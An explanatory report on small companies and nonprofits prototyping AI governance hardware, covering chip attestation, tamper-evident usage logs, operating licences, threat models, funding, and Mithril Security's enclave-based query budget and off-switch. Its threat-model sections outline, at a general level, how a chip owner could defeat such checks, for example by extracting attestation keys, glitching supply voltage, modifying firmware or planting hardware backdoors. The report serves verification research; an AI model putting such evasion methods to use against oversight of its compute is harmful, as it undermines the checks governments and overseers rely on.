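# Startups and Engineering Nonprofits Building Prototype AI Governance Hardware and Firmware

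## The task, the basic techniques and the stages of maturity

AI governance hardware is equipment that lets an outside party check how an organisation uses its AI chips, or that keeps those chips within agreed limits. Often the only new part is firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or circuit board. Proposed uses range from enforcing export controls to policing a treaty on advanced AI. Large chip makers supply much of the underlying technology. A few small companies and engineering nonprofits, among them Mithril Security, Lucid Computing, Amodo Design, TamperSec and Ulyssean, build prototypes for governance itself. The main open question is how far each prototype is from withstanding an owner who tries to defeat it.

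### The case of a foreign data centre

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will run a powerful AI model before it has passed a common set of safety tests, and that neither will use AI for covert influence campaigns. One wants to check that a data centre on the other's territory complies. The owner reasonably refuses to give a rival government its models, training data or users' conversations. Inspectors could count the machines, but a rack running a permitted model looks much like one running a forbidden model.

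In this case the data centre's owner is the prover, the party that operates the chips and wants to show that it follows a rule. The foreign government is the verifier, which checks the prover's claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, divides the verifier's problem into declared and undeclared work. The verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described and follows the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a hidden one. The prototypes deal mainly with known data centres, although checking a chip's location can also help expose hidden ones.

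Three functions recur in the designs: attestation, usage logs and policy enforcement.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software loaded on it, which a remote party can check. Commercial products already include it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending today's piecemeal attestation to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check.

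A usage log is a record of what the chips did that the prover cannot later alter without detection. The most detailed design for the two-government case is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. In this design, network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link without interrupting it, record everything that enters and leaves the AI servers. The verifier receives only short fingerprints of that traffic. The prover keeps the traffic itself and a manifest that lists which fingerprints belong to which piece of work. Later the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a sealed checking environment inside its own building. Computers there rerun the declared work to check whether it gives the recorded output, a technique called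 recomputation.

Policy enforcement goes further and stops the chip from doing forbidden work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one version, an operating licence. This is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically for the chip to keep running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof casing. Its firmware could, for example, block any training run above a set size unless the developer includes particular safety features. Enforcement is the least developed of the three functions. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes its mechanisms as still largely policy proposals, with no chip design that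 anyone could build from.

### Hashes, signatures, roots of trust and enclaves

The fingerprint just mentioned is a hash, a short string computed from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, changing one bit gives a different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash. This lets a prover commit to data without showing them. The prover sends the hash *h* = *H*(*x*) today and keeps the data *x*. If it has to produce *x* next year, anyone allowed to see *x* can recompute the hash and compare it with *h* to check whether the data have been altered.

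Hashes show that data have not changed, but not who produced the data. Engineers use digital signatures for that. The signer holds a private key, which alone can produce valid signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them. A certificate is a signed message stating that a given public key belongs to a given device. Certificates form chains, in which the key certified by one certificate signs the next. The first key in the chain has to be trusted without a certificate from an earlier key.

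Remote attestation begins at a root of trust, the component whose integrity every later check depends on. It usually holds a secret key. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, describes roots of trust as the parts that somebody has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. The verifier can examine everything above the root but has to trust the root itself, generally on the manufacturer's word.

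An enclave is an isolated area of a processor whose code and data should be out of reach of the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists three properties of a current enclave: hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the host system never holds, hardware detects tampering with that memory, and the processor can attest to what software it loaded. Companies sell this as confidential computing, mostly so that customers can process private data on rented machines. Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slows computation. They assumed that the protection works and explicitly left out whether it holds against a particular adversary.

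### Attestation step by step

The H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU (a type of AI chip), is an example of how these techniques work together. NVIDIA publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and by reading NVIDIA's patents.

1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique to that chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
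2. When the chip powers up, permanent boot code runs first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it start, and so on up the stack. This is secure boot. The chip also measures the firmware, which in this field simply means hashing it. It mixes the fused secret with some of those measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, so the key that signs reports depends on the firmware as well as on the chip.
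3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, an unpredictable number called a nonce. The chip must include the nonce in what it signs. Without this step a prover could save a clean report in January and replay it in June.
4. The chip returns a report signed with the attestation key. On the H100 the report has room for 64 measurements, each a hash of some component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A further block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions.
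5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that root, in case a doctored driver supplies a false one. It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Then it downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

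The GPU is only part of an AI server. The host processor produces its own report on the virtual machine that sends work to the GPU, and a remote party checks both reports together, as Asad and Grunseid describe.

NVIDIA is involved in nearly every step. It makes the key, signs the firmware, publishes the expected values and runs the revocation server. Birkholz and colleagues separate the party that judges a report from the parties that vouch for the device and supply the reference values, and note that a manufacturer typically fills the last two roles. Relying on the manufacturer this much suits a bank renting servers in its own country, but a government that suspects the manufacturer of working with a rival state would find it harder to accept.

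### What a valid report does not prove

NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that software receives, including the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match. A forbidden model can run on a genuine chip with authentic firmware, so in the two-government case, passing these checks is by itself only weak evidence that no such model is running.

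Designers can extend the measurement to the program, the model and the data, which the enclave hashes before it starts work. *PAL*M* (2026), a research system for attesting properties of generative models, builds on this idea. But an approved program running an approved model can still serve a banned purpose, and Cankaya treats that as the hardest violation to catch. Attestation cannot detect it without some record of the inputs and outputs.

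The measurements may also be out of date. The nonce proves only that the chip signed after the challenge arrived, and the chip may have taken the measurements at start-up weeks before. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device's state can also change immediately after it signs.

A report covers only the chip that produced it, and the prover may own a thousand others that never report. Workload certificates, which are signed records of individual jobs, have the same problem, since a prover can show authentic certificates for some jobs and delete the rest. Baker and colleagues propose secure boot that nobody can switch off, with firmware that always writes the record.

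All of this assumes that the attestation key has stayed secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign any report they like, and researchers have broken commercial enclaves more than once.

### When the owner is the adversary

Ordinary data-centre security protects the owner's property from intruders, so the owner hires the guards, locks the racks and installs the updates. Confidential computing already departs from this, since it protects a customer from the company that runs the machines. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's threat model as covering an operator who controls the host software, manipulates traffic between processor and GPU, reflashes firmware and pulls GPUs out of their slots. The model excludes an operator who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside. *PAL*M* covers fewer physical attacks, excluding devices inserted on the memory bus and physically swapped GPUs.

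These exclusions are sensible for a cloud company, because a provider whose staff took customers' chips apart would risk its whole business for one customer's data. A prover under a treaty, by contrast, owns the machines, has as much time as it likes, and can practise on spare copies in secret until an attack works reliably. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

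How much this matters depends on who the owner is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies avoiding a fee or a reporting duty will mostly modify weakly protected firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups in permissive jurisdictions can also use selective physical attacks, such as disturbing the supply voltage as a chip checks its licence. States can edit a chip's circuits with ion beams, but this does not scale to thousands of chips, so Ansari considers a backdoor planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state.

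In Cankaya's worst case, the verifier is also a threat, because it wants to steal the prover's models and would use the monitoring equipment to do it. Neither side can then rely on a chip the other made, and inspection does not help much, because researchers have built hardware trojans by altering only the chemical doping of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya proposes having each side's devices repeat the same calculation and releasing a result only when the devices' outputs match. Both sides then need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters.

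Baker and colleagues give a more commercial reason for moving verification off the AI chip. When one chip both runs the work and verifies it, tighter security may slow the product or delay its release, and a flaw in the silicon may mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A separate device avoids that trade-off, but it can monitor the chip only from outside, so what the chip did has to be inferred.

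One feature of the treaty case favours the defender. A state that has signed an agreement usually wants its cheating to stay hidden. Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, whom the verifier deters when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. Random checks raise *p* cheaply. If 1% of the logged records conceal forbidden work and the verifier examines 500 at random, it hits at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The sum holds only if the forbidden work is in the log at all and the check would recognise it, which is where the engineering gets difficult.

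It also leaves open how to respond when a hash fails to match, which may be due to cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The deterrent weakens if cheats can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Somebody therefore has to run the equipment long enough to learn how it normally fails.

Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which an attack should leave evidence that a later inspection can find. This may be a better standard than perfect resistance to tampering. CNAS likewise thought that tamper-evident chips could suffice where inspectors can visit occasionally. Both approaches depend on the owner letting inspectors in.

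### Five stages of maturity

Given such an adversary, showing that a device works is only weak evidence that a verifier could rely on it. This section therefore separates five stages of maturity by the evidence each requires.

| Stage | What exists | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Software or a device performs its function under conditions that the builder chose | Public code, or an account detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the result |
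| Bench prototype | A component works in a laboratory | Published measurements, such as speed, error rate or share of violations detected, with a description of the set-up |
| Pilot on working hardware | A complete system runs on servers that do real AI work, with the owner's cooperation | Operating records: how much of the work the system covered, how much it slowed the servers, how often it raised false alarms |
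| Attacked pilot | An independent red team, specialists paid to find a system's weaknesses, tries to defeat the installed system | Public results, successful attacks included, from a team that the builder does not control |
| Adversarial deployment | The system runs in facilities whose owner, possibly a state, has physical access and a motive to cheat | Red-team results under the same physical access, inspections of devices in service, and a tested procedure for telling faults from violations |

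The term "attacked pilot" comes from Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company's definition requires a composed system on operating hardware, live workloads, and independent adversarial testing with public results. Under its plan, the red team writes the tests and Lucid does not see them in advance. This matters because a builder who knows the test plan can prepare for it.

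The stages apply to whole systems. If a network tap has excellent bench results but nobody has assembled the system it belongs to, that system is still at the bench stage. Sales alone do not move a product past the pilot stage. A thousand paying customers show that the product runs and that people want it, but not that it withstands attempts to break it, because those customers chose to install it and had no reason to try.

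This scale is stricter than the technology-readiness scales common in engineering. In Ansari's adaptation of one of those, the top grade, "currently deployable", requires only that functional prototypes or production systems exist. However, Ansari distinguishes between uses, grading remote attestation with commercial enclaves as near-term (it needs engineering but no fundamental research) and attestation fit for governance one grade lower, among mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes.

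A pilot that a red team breaks still counts as an attacked pilot and does not drop to an earlier stage of maturity. Its builder now knows what to fix, but no verifier should rely on it in that state.

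## The teams and their funding

Testing a pilot against attack requires engineers, a rack of working AI servers and a red team, and someone has to fund them before any treaty or regulator exists to create demand. The known funding so far has come from venture investors, philanthropic funders and, to a lesser extent, governments. The table covers six teams. "Unconfirmed" means that neither the team nor a backer has given a reliable figure or name.

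| Team | Form, founding and people | Known backers | What it says it builds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril Security | Paris startup, founded in 2022 by Raphaël Millet, Daniel Huynh and Mehdi Bessaa; at least 18 people at one point | Auriga Partners, Polytechnique Ventures, IT-Farm, UC Berkeley's incubator | Enclave software for private AI; later, agents that operate websites | Sold to H Company in 2024 |
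| Lucid Computing | Startup, co-founded by Kristian Rönn (chief executive) and Greg Kollmer; size unconfirmed | Investors unconfirmed; a government pays for the red team on its testbed | Computing clusters whose operation outsiders can check cryptographically | Running a testbed; product in private alpha |
| Amodo Design | Hardware engineering firm; founding date and size unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Network taps, traffic hashing, power analysis, memory wipes | Building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA servers |
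| TamperSec | Hardware company; founding date and size unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware | Has advertised for two engineers and a business development lead |
| Ulyssean | Startup, founded in 2025, led by Jacob Lagerros; size unconfirmed | Entrepreneur First | Software and hardware for AI data centres | In its backer's portfolio; product details unconfirmed |
| Open tamper-proof hardware team in the Protocol Labs directory | Identity unconfirmed | Philanthropic seed funding, donor and sum unconfirmed | Open designs for chips that enforce policies locally | Has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere |

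### Five working teams

Lucid Computing has a research arm and a commercial product, which are aimed at rather different customers. This difference matters for the argument about commercial pressure below. According to *Lucid Computing*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Rönn co-founded the company Normative and before that worked on global catastrophic risks at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Kollmer co-developed a wireless sensor network for landslide warnings as an engineering student. The company also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, a proposed open standard for proving which jurisdiction a processor is in.

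Amodo's current project is the closest of the six to the two-government case. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Separate workstreams cover components such as tap design and memory wipes. The finished system would move Amodo from the bench stage to the pilot stage if the servers do real AI work and the firm publishes operating records.

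TamperSec makes one type of product, a secure enclosure for AI hardware. In a hiring notice, the company said the enclosure is meant to protect models and data from theft and to stop an owner from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. It also claimed that the enclosure prevents nanometre-scale modifications to a chip, a strong claim that needs bench measurements to support it. One of the three advertised posts was for business development, so TamperSec was looking for customers while it was still hiring people to design the sensor layers.

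Ulyssean has disclosed the least. In a profile, Entrepreneur First, which invests in founders at a very early stage, describes the company as building for "mission-critical operations in AI data centers", which could cover anything from verification to ordinary equipment monitoring. Lagerros's history is better evidence of an interest in governance. According to the same profile, he co-founded Lightcone, a nonprofit, and has advised on AI security at the White House and at BIS, the US agency that administers export controls. But a founder's background is weak evidence about a product, so Ulyssean cannot yet be placed at any of the five stages.

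The sixth team is harder to identify. The directory of Protocol Labs, a company best known for decentralised data storage, describes a group designing open, tamper-proof hardware that could check how it is being used and disable itself after a violation. The group has hosted workshops, demonstrated prototypes and raised philanthropic seed money. Its aims closely match those of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), the design with a separate guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed. The team probably belongs to that effort or does related work, but the shared aims do not establish which organisation it is, so crediting its prototypes to a named company would be a guess.

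### Mithril Security's history and sale

Mithril is the only one of the six that is no longer an independent company. In an early blog post, *This Is Mithril Security*, Huynh said its goal was to make confidential computing usable by any data scientist, even with sensitive or regulated data. That goal did not include AI governance. By the time of the post, the team had grown from 2 people to 18, with offices at Station F, a startup campus in Paris, and a place in an accelerator at Berkeley.

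Investors backed Mithril Security's privacy business. Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI* reported the funding alongside BlindBox, a product that let customers use a language model without the model's owner seeing their data. Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round backed by Auriga Partners* (2023) dated the round to May 2023 and valued it at $1.31 million. Mithril's total funding is sometimes given as $1.7 million, which would require about $0.4 million from other sources, but nobody has confirmed that total.

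The company then moved into a different market with LaVague, a framework it had developed for building AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. In *IT manager*, a job advertisement online in November 2024, Mithril Security called LaVague its "primary business focus" and said it planned to reach 50 employees within a year. But it had not dropped security altogether. Wizbii's *Offers “Station F”*, a list of vacancies from autumn 2024, included a fixed-term post at Mithril for a hardware security engineer.

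The buyer was H Company, a Paris startup that builds AI agents and had raised $220 million in its seed round. The sale is well documented, because H's chief executive at the time, Charles Kantor, discussed it on the record in Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025). The date is less certain. Sifted, which covers European startups, dates the purchase to 2024 without giving a month. Longterm Wiki (2026) gives June 2024, but its own automated check found no mention of the sale in the source it cited. Other accounts give May 2025, probably because the news only came out that spring.

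The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025), summarising Sifted's first report, places the acquisition before the release of Runner H, H's first agent. H released Runner H in November 2024, so if that order is right, the sale took place in 2024, no later than November.

Mithril published some of its governance work in July 2024, a month after its supposed sale. It was still recruiting under its own name that autumn, so it could have published the work either as an independent company or as a newly bought one that kept its brand. The July publication is therefore not evidence for or against the June sale date.

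Kantor told Sifted that H had bought Mithril for its security expertise and its people. Kantor said that Mithril's web automation product "was not our angle" and that H did not use that technology. The French Tech Journal, however, more or less reported that H, an agent company, wanted Mithril's agent software. By Kantor's account, then, Mithril's security skills had commercial value, but H's business was automating office work, and no evidence suggests that it continued the governance prototypes.

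### The Longview call

Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, has made the most detailed public statement of what a funder wants from this field. In 2025 it invited proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms, its term for features of chips and their surroundings that can verify or enforce rules on AI. It planned to distribute between $2 million and $10 million, and companies, nonprofits, academics and individuals from any country could apply. How much Longview awarded, and to which teams, is unconfirmed.

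Longview wanted designs that somebody could put into use within one to five years. It therefore favoured firmware updates and equipment added to existing chips over anything that needed a new chip design. It gave priority to four mechanisms:

- Location checks based on how quickly a chip answers messages from servers in known places. A prototype should find the chip to within roughly 100 to 500 km, withstand sophisticated spoofing and work across many data centres.
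- Offline licensing, a form of the operating licence that CNAS described, preferably on current NVIDIA hardware.
- Limits on outgoing bandwidth, so that nobody can quickly copy out a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, fill hundreds of gigabytes.
- Sensors that measure power draw, electromagnetic emissions or heat in order to tell training a model from running one.

The call also covered secure enclosures that could be fitted to leading NVIDIA GPUs. Longview raised practical questions that researchers can skip in a laboratory demonstration, such as whether to enclose one chip or a whole rack, how to cool the contents, and how technicians would reach them for repairs. TamperSec's product clearly fits this part of the call, but that does not show that Longview paid for it.

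Longview planned for a narrower adversary than the worst case in the previous section. It used the CNAS report's three types of adversary. Minimal adversaries, such as most private companies, do not look for ways to break rules, and Longview thought a verifier could check them without special hardware. Overt adversaries do not much mind being caught, and Longview thought hardware probably could not stop them. It directed its money at covert adversaries, the kind that Cankaya's random checks are meant to deter. That is a sensible use of a small budget, since detection is cheaper than prevention, but it means the specification does not cover a state that is prepared to break an agreement openly.

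Longview gave less attention to hardware backdoors, Ansari's main worry about states. It would consider surveys and position papers on them but did not prioritize work on detecting them. A team could therefore deliver everything Longview requested in the call and still leave a foreign verifier with good reason to distrust the chip.

In its call, Longview offered to fund red-teaming of existing features, such as secure boot and the storage of secret keys, as well as of new devices. It was especially interested in flaws that no patch can fix once a chip has left the factory, and it wanted results that would convince non-technical observers. Testers of new devices had to work closely with the developers. This saves time and probably finds more flaws, but it makes it somewhat harder to run tests whose plan the developers do not see in advance. Such tests are still possible if the testers keep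 control over what they try and what they publish.

Separately, Longview was exploring a seed grant of $2 million to $10 million for a focused research organisation, a temporary body with its own full-time staff, to build flexHEG devices. It hoped for working versions in two to three years. Longview wanted a single organisation because the hardware, firmware and security problems depend on one another, so separate small projects might never produce a device whose parts work together. It was still looking for founders, which suggests that in 2025 no existing team was clearly able to do the whole job.

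### Other philanthropic and public money

FlexHEG has had other supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant programme, has reportedly given $4.1 million for flexHEG work, though this figure is unconfirmed. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, commissioned work on the concept. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported Mithril's enclave demonstrations. The amounts that ARIA and the Future of Life Institute contributed are also unconfirmed.

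The full job might cost around $30 million, the budget for a three-year programme proposed in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple. The money could go to a focused research organisation or to a programme modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency, with competing teams. Ammann and Dalrymple wanted the design to be open so that independent researchers could look for backdoors, and they argued against the usual disconnected academic grants.

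If Longview spent the full $10 million of its call and the reported Survival and Flourishing Fund total is right, their combined funding would be about $14 million, less than half of the $30 million budget given by Ammann and Dalrymple. Much of Longview's money was also meant for other mechanisms. The budget's first target was a mature prototype shown to work in a relevant environment, roughly the pilot stage, after which industry would take over, so $30 million would not pay for a finished system. The figure should be treated as an order of magnitude, since Ammann and Dalrymple give no breakdown and are seeking funding for a design from the flexHEG reports, which they co-wrote.

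They argue that the hardware needs outside money even though there is demand for it. They compare AI to the used-car trade before the odometer, when buyers could not tell how far a car had been driven and were reluctant to pay. AI developers would like to prove that a model passed a test, and data-centre operators would like to prove that nobody had altered a customer's job. But no single firm has the mix of skills, money and incentives to build the hardware, they argue, and much of the benefit is a public good that nobody can charge for. The market might eventually produce the hardware, but too late for the data centres that companies will build over the next few years.

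The odometer is a slightly awkward example for them, since dishonest sellers wind odometers back. A device can make a market work well enough for ordinary buyers even if its owner can easily cheat it, and commercial customers may not demand much more security than that.

### Grants, venture capital and customers

Teams have incentives to do different work depending on how they are funded. A grant can pay for work that nobody would buy, such as proving that a device fails. According to Amodo, for example, a government funds the red team for Lucid's testbed. Few companies would spend sales revenue on attacks on their own product if the results became public. But grants end, and governance equipment would need maintenance and security updates for years. A team that relies on two or three funders is also vulnerable if any one of them changes its mind.

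Venture investors look for companies that will grow quickly and then be sold or listed. Governance hardware is a poor fit because most of its market depends on laws and treaties that do not exist yet. A founder who wants venture money needs a market that exists today, and enterprise security is the obvious one. Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI* describes a round raised by a company that sells confidential computing to businesses. That round was about 18 times Mithril's pre-seed round and more than twice the most that Longview planned to distribute. SiliconANGLE's *ZeroRISC raises $10M to expand open-source silicon security platform* (2025) reported a smaller raise, equal to Longview's upper limit, by a company that sells an open-source root of trust.

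Customer revenue can last longer than either, and customers quickly find out whether a product works in everyday use. In governance, however, the verifier needs the evidence, but the likely buyer is the prover or one of its clients. A prover wants a certificate that is cheap, does not slow its servers and rarely raises an alarm. It has no reason to pay extra for sensors that would catch its own staff probing a chip. Company auditors have a similar conflict of interest because they are paid by the firms they audit, and the law sets rules on their independence.

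There is still a good case that commercial demand sustains this work, because commercial and governance hardware share many components. Longview notes that AI developers increasingly want hardware security, and are hiring for it, because their model weights are valuable and easy to copy. An enclosure that stops a thief from reaching the weights also makes it harder for an owner to reach the attestation key. A location service that helps a chip exporter satisfy regulators could later support a treaty, and Longview invited applications from organisations able to sell such a service. Sales could also keep an experienced team together through years when no government is buying.

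The opposing case is that paying customers draw teams toward compliance and privacy products and away from defending against a hostile owner. Lucid Computing shows some signs of this. The documentation for its private alpha describes "AI Passports", cryptographic certificates about an AI system's safety, and a catalogue of automated checks with a "compliance crosswalk", apparently a guide to which check meets which regulatory requirement. The product relies on Intel's and AMD's commercial enclaves. It suits a company that wants to reassure its regulator, but such a customer is close to Longview's minimal adversary, the type that Longview thought needed no special hardware. Lucid's testbed shows that the company has not given up on harder adversaries.

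Mithril's history only partly supports the worry. The company started in privacy and later took on governance demonstrations, so customers did not pull it from governance into privacy. It eventually moved to web automation, which is unrelated to either. The case suggests that governance was never a business that could support the company, and that the team could easily apply its skills elsewhere once something more promising came along. But this is a single case, and a startup with €1.2 million might have changed course whatever it was building.

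Commercial money seems likely to fund shared components such as better attestation and cheaper enclosures, which have buyers. The later stages of maturity, such as a published attack by an independent team or protection against an owner with unlimited time and spare chips, mostly lack buyers and will probably need grants or public contracts.

### The July 2026 appeal

Governments could change this by becoming customers. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. Such tools would let the United States and China both slow down without relying on each other's promises.

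The appeal matters because these companies would be among the provers. A developer that expects rules on pacing has some reason to want verification that reveals little about its models, and its cooperation would make pilots on real servers much easier to arrange. But a request for support does not itself provide funding. Amodo, which reports the request, also builds the tools and stands to gain from any programme that follows.

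Amodo says it also needs companies and governments to tell it which claims are most important to verify, a problem that money alone would not fix. In its examples, a verifier might want to check that certain chips only run models and never train them, that the model in use is the one that passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Checking these claims takes partly different equipment. Until a company or government sets priorities, the teams have to guess at the specification, and they will tend to put private customers with clear orders first.

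## Mithril Security's enclave demonstrations with the Future of Life Institute

No government was setting priorities, so Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute chose two problems themselves and built a tool for each. AIGovTool, released in November 2023, lets a model's owner lend it out while keeping control over its use. AICert, announced in July 2024, produces a signed record of how a model was trained.

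Both projects are now inactive. According to a public index of code repositories, the code for Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023) last changed on 30 November 2023, the day it was announced, and was still unchanged when the index entry was refreshed in April 2025. The code for Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) last changed on 25 June 2024, four weeks before the announcement, and the index showed nothing newer in May 2025. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI developers, describes AICert as still under development in August 2025, which seems to overstate the project's activity.

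Mithril presented both as proofs of concept, meant to show that security hardware already on sale can carry out a governance rule using code that anyone can download and run. They did that, which puts them at the demonstration stage. Some of the accompanying claims went well beyond what they showed.

### How AIGovTool works

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian that owns a powerful model and a borrower that wants to run it on its own servers. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights, which anyone hosting a model can normally copy easily. The borrower is the prover and the custodian is the verifier. The Institute suggested that the United States might lease advanced models to allied countries under such an arrangement.

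AIGovTool runs the model in an enclave built with Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a feature of some Intel processors that isolates a single program. Mithril built it on BlindAI, its earlier open-source software for running models inside enclaves. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out nine steps:

1. The custodian ships the borrower a server that supports enclaves.
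2. The custodian starts a server of its own and sets a budget, meaning the number of requests that the borrower's users may make at first.
3. The enclave starts up with no model in it, contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation report. The custodian checks that the enclave is genuine and has loaded the expected code. During the same exchange the two sides agree on an encryption key, so the custodian knows that the encrypted channel ends inside the enclave it has just checked.
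4. The custodian sends the model through that channel.
5. A user on the borrower's side sends a query.
6. The enclave checks the budget. If any is left, it runs the model and returns the result.
7. Once the budget has run out, the enclave asks the custodian's server for more.
8. The custodian approves or refuses.
9. The custodian may shut its server down at any time, after which every query fails.

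Suppose the custodian sets a budget of 100 queries. The enclave answers the first 100 and rejects the 101st. If the custodian then grants another 50, the enclave stops again after query 150. If the custodian instead shuts down its server after query 40, query 41 fails, even though the borrower had 60 left.

That last case depends on when the enclave contacts the custodian's server, which Mithril describes in two ways. In one passage the enclave does so before every inference, but in the nine steps it does so only when the budget has run out. Under the second description, the borrower could presumably use the remaining 60 queries after the shutdown. In Mithril's demonstration, the enclave refused access once the custodian's server was off, which fits the first description better.

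### What the enclave enforced and what the demonstration assumed

Mithril ran the system with COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor. The demonstration showed a user hitting the query limit and a user losing access after the shutdown. It used no GPUs, because SGX protects only work done on the main processor. Mithril's write-up gives no timings, so it is unclear how much the enclave slowed the model. Millet later conceded in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that using BlindAI for large language models without GPUs was quite unrealistic.

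If SGX works as intended, the enclave prevented the borrower from reading the weights in memory or removing the query counter from the software. An altered program would have failed attestation and never received a model. Restarting the server would not have helped the borrower much either, since a restarted enclave is empty and has to get the model from the custodian again.

The main assumption was that the processor can resist attacks by its owner. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged this when it called the system "not necessarily deployable as is" because the processors were slow and some hardware attacks still needed a remedy. The demonstration did not test this assumption, and following the published instructions does not test it either. They install the enclave on rented machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft controls the processor and the supposedly untrusted borrower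 has no physical access to it.

The custodian also has to assume that the approved code is good. Mithril Security's *How does BlindAI protect your data?* warns that attestation confirms which program is running but does not check what that program does. Attestation also relies on a file of expected values on the verifier's side, and an attacker who alters that file could get the verifier to accept a different enclave. The borrower takes a risk too, because SGX protects the enclave from the host machine but not the host from the enclave. An allied government would be installing another country's software on its own network, though it could at least read the source code first.

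Mithril hired the security firm Quarkslab to examine BlindAI, and Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) reported eight findings, none of them critical or exploitable. They rated only one as a vulnerability, of low severity, because somebody could exhaust the server's memory by uploading many models. The other seven were weaknesses noted for information, such as the use of a constant zero instead of a fresh nonce when requesting a signed report. Millet later summarised the audit as finding no vulnerabilities, which slightly overstates the result.

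The audit is only weak evidence about AIGovTool's security. Quarkslab tested BlindAI's server code within a fixed time and left out the client software, which it said could easily become a way in for attackers. It also did not examine the budget or off-switch. Mithril has since stopped maintaining BlindAI, and the last change recorded in Mithril Security's *blindai* (2022) was in March 2024. Anyone reusing AIGovTool today would have to find and fix newer flaws themselves.

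### Limits of the query budget and the off-switch

The custodian wanted trustworthy figures on how much computing the borrower does, and AIGovTool gave it a count of queries. For COVIDNet, that count closely tracks the amount of computing, because image classifiers of this kind usually scale every picture to a fixed size, so each query takes about the same amount of computing.

For a language model they can be very different. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for one query at

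*C* ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *T* is the number of tokens (word fragments) that it reads and writes. With 7 billion parameters, a query of 50 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹¹ operations and one of 50,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁴. A budget of 100 queries could therefore allow 7 × 10¹³ operations or a thousand times as many. Counting tokens would fix most of this, and the enclave could easily do it because it sees every input and output.

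The off-switch works by withholding permission, so a borrower cannot keep the model running by cutting the cable to the custodian. But a power cut, a network fault or an attack that floods the custodian's server with traffic would have the same effect as a deliberate shutdown, stopping the model for every borrower at once. A hospital might accept this risk for a research tool, but probably not for one its doctors rely on. A government would be giving a foreign supplier the power to turn off a service without notice.

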